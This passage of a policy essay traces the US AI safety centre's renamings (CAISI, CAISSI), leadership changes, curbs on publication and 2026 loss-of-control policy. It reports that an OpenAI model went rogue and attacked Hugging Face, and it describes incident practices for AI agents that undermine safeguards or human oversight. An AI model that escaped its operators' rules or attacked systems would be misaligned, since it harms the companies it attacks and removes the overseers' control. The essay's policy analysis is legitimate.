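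Most of the centre's stated priorities were commercial or strategic. In March 2026, NIST (2026) presented five of them to its advisers. The centre would support the adoption of AI in the American economy, promote American AI abroad, track competition with China, help companies deploy AI securely, and protect American AI from adversaries. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) reports that the centre agreed the same month to help federal agencies assess and adopt AI tools. We would expect this if a new government's priorities had driven the change. British ministers had also made AI adoption a goal, but mostly left it to bodies other than the institute.

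The public evaluations changed most clearly. In 2024 the two institutes had jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. After the renaming, the models that the American centre assessed by name on NIST's website were Chinese, including GLM-5.2, from the company formerly called Zhipu AI, and several DeepSeek models. On 23 July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured, among other things, how well the model could turn a known software vulnerability into a complete working attack, a subject both institutes had studied under their old names. Rivalry with China had influenced the choice of model and what the government wanted the public to read about it.

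The American government had much less work on bias to remove. In early 2025, Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* argued that the institute had not published a single document that deserved to be called "woke". Most of its staff worried about catastrophic risks, while its parent agency paid more attention to bias and misinformation. Like Shakeel Hashim of Transformer, the newsletter blamed the confusion on the broad use of "AI safety", which led many people in Washington to suspect the institute of censorship it had nothing to do with. The newsletter called for the government to keep the institute and increase its funding. This supports the idea that the word "safety" had a worse reputation than the institute's work, although the institute's research agreement had mentioned fairness until NIST removed the reference in March 2025.

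### Christiano stayed, and Burns lasted four days

Paul Christiano's career is an unusually direct test of whether effective altruism made the institute unacceptable, because his ties to the movement were controversial even before he was appointed in April 2024. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* reported the appointment. In the summer of 2026, Transformer reported that he was still the head of AI safety, a title that contains the word Lutnick had dropped. Officials who wanted to purge the movement's influence would have had strong reason to start with him. They may have kept him because people with his expertise are hard to replace, but that would mean his expertise mattered more to them than his associations.

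The treatment of Collin Burns suggests the opposite. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the centre. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives the department's account that officials selected someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. According to Transformer, the White House removed him four days after he started. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a copy of a Wall Street Journal report, says the White House abruptly asked him to resign, and that some officials attributed the request to the White House's feud with Anthropic.

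The reported quarrel was with Anthropic itself and happened ten months after the renaming, though dislike of effective altruism might have contributed, since the company has old links to the movement. Trump still invited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to the White House in September to sign an agreement on AI. At most, the affair shows that in April 2026 someone could lose a job over a connection with Anthropic.

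Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first administration who had since spent almost four years at the research nonprofit MITRE, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Fall resigned after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only weeks before, took over as acting director of CAISI, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). He still held both jobs in November.

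### Security officials took control of publication

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gave security a larger part in evaluating AI models. According to the Hindustan Times copy, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, soon told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. White House officials had already made the centre take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre kept testing models, but some officials complained that the order had directed a new group to do work the centre was already doing.

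The dispute had little to do with a stigma on safety. Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted security officials to have more say because Anthropic's Mythos and similar models could carry out cyber-attacks. David Sacks, who had long attacked "doomers", warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow the release of new models. OpenAI defended the centre and asked for it to have more money and responsibility. The people who restricted the centre in 2026 were therefore those who took at least some severe risks most seriously.

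The halt was partial, since the joint report on Kimi K3 came out the following month. AP's statement in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" was too broad, because the centre was still issuing guidance. But members of Congress had been asking since August why it had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. The public could find the centre's criticisms of several Chinese models more easily than its current judgements of American ones. The centre may be finding serious faults in American models and reporting them privately, but outsiders can't tell. For the same reason, it is unfair to judge the quality of its tests by how seldom companies mention them.

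The centre also had little part in decisions about the most powerful models. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, Fall received briefings and his staff apparently tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but Bessent, Sacks, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders had more influence. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and its article argued for a stronger centre. But the Wall Street Journal gave a similar account of the centre's weakness, noting that a White House national security memo left the centre out of a section on AI threats.

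### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

In September 2026, several leaders of AI companies asked for the AI race to be slowed or better supervised. Trump answered, according to Axios, that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later he met technology executives at the White House and signed two documents with different purposes.

An executive order told officials to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", as far as the law allowed. The order defined the new term as the same technologies that the old one covers in federal law, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*. Trump objected to "artificial" because it sounded fake. NIST's general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), has a revision date of 30 September, the day after the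 order. By October the centre had its third name in three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its duties, as listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are largely those Lutnick set in June 2025, including the focus on "demonstrable risks".

Trump was promoting AI when he told federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". His administration could evidently drop a word for the sake of presentation without changing the work it described, which makes the removal of "safety" in 2025 weaker evidence of what officials thought of safety research. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) noted that he treated AI's troubles as a branding problem, although a recent poll had found that 79% of Americans thought AI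 safety was more important than having frontier models.

The wording was also odd for a government supposedly afraid of sounding like "doomers". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* pointed out that researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. This is usually the kind of AI that people have in mind when they fear that AI will destroy humanity. Trump may not have known or cared about this, but he was not avoiding their vocabulary.

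The other document was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). The companies promised to monitor the capabilities and "alignment" of their frontier models during training and deployment, and to guard against cyber, biological and chemical threats. They also promised to hire outside assessors and set up independent board committees to receive the results. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". By November the administration had not explained how it would check compliance.

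In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI, including on cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches. Trump also asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks. Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some people thought this might bring the centre more attention and money, while others feared that politicians would change or suppress its findings.

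### Loss of control under other names

American officials began to deal openly with loss of control in the autumn of 2026, mostly without using the phrase. In October the centre, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices cover cases where AI agents, without instruction, undermine the rules and safeguards that limit a task or preserve human oversight. Under the practices, companies should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work, and notify the government. British ministers in 2023 would have called almost all of this "loss of control".

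In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on incident management for more than 400 people, following the AI Action Plan's request about emergencies. The resulting report, summarised in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers cyber-attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and "unintended actions". On 24 November 2026 the centre asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is evaluators' term for how much an AI model improves what a person could do without it, for example in planning a biological attack.

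Officials gained a demonstrable example of loss of control in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The next day Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had removed "safety" from his proposed name for the institute in 2024, told a House hearing that "the loss of control at OpenAI" underlined the urgency of the centre's mission, FedScoop reported. In early 2025 he had spoken of catastrophic misuse without mentioning loss of control. Planning for emergencies had begun before the attack, but the attack probably explains why the October practices concentrate on agents that escape their operators' rules.

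Disbelief in the risk is a better explanation than the stigma of effective altruism for why American policy left out loss of control and later took it up again. Evidence can overcome disbelief, but the stigma should have kept the subject out while the movement's reputation remained poor, and nothing suggests that its reputation had improved in Trump's circle by October 2026. A change of advisers may also have made the return easier, since Sacks and Sriram Krishnan had left their White House posts earlier in the year. The accord's use of "alignment", a term that the AI safety field made familiar, is further evidence that officials could accept the field's ideas when they thought them useful.

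The censorship explanation fits the evidence better. American policy covers weapons, hacking and now uncontrolled agents, but official statements about the centre's new role do not mention misinformation or discrimination. The administration readily returned to extreme risks but still objected to including misinformation and discrimination under "safety".

By December 2026, officials in both countries were describing severe risk in terms of security. On 2 December, American security agencies warned that new models had made discoveries affecting some of the encryption in use, though they saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Two days earlier, Andy Burnham, by then the British prime minister, had said that the world had reached a "tipping point" because frontier models were advancing much faster than anyone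 expected. He promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027 and hoped for a global agreement. His language was closer to that of the Bletchley summit than the Paris one. The Jakarta Post reported his remarks alongside AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

### What critics think the governments gave up

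Many critics think that keeping the weapons tests is too low a standard. Two weeks after the American renaming, Serena Oduro of the research group Data & Society argued that the centre was turning from work with universities and civil society towards the needs of industry. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) also described how NIST proposed a working group on "Society and Technology" for its new institute in November 2023. She asked for concerns such as bias to be part of every group's work, but NIST instead turned that group into "Safety & Security". Lutnick therefore completed a narrowing that had begun under Biden.

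Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told AP that treating model safety as a matter of national security encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Evidence from 2026 supports him on secrecy. As a civilian agency, the centre could once share its findings with researchers and the public, but the administration restricted this soon after security officials became more involved. Britain's security institute kept publishing its results, which suggests that American decisions, rather than the word "security", caused the loss of openness.

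Voluntary access is a weakness in both countries. Companies that dislike an evaluation can limit the next one or hire a different evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that claims about AI safety "still rely entirely" on tests by companies or by contractors they choose. That overlooks dozens of government evaluations, though these depend on the companies' consent and many remain secret. In October the same organisation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the United States should not accept AI's high-stakes results "entirely on the basis of institutional faith". Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn, speaking to AP, asked what government testing was for if the White House was also encouraging the largest companies to arrange their own.

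Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told AP that there is still no standard way to test how safely they act. If an agent books a flight, for example, older tests would check only whether the booking was right and would miss a serious mistake along the way. A larger budget would help, and the American centre has support for one from both parties. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". Obernolte's bill would give it $20 million a year, though he thinks it needs closer to $100 million, and the senior Democrat on his committee said she would have supported that amount.

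Funding alone would not oblige anyone to act on the centre's findings. Obernolte's bill would establish the centre in law, making it harder for a hostile administration to abolish, but Transformer thought the bill would mostly let the centre continue its present work. The broader draft he wrote with Lori Trahan would require frontier companies to hire a licensed auditor, though they could still ignore the auditor's advice.
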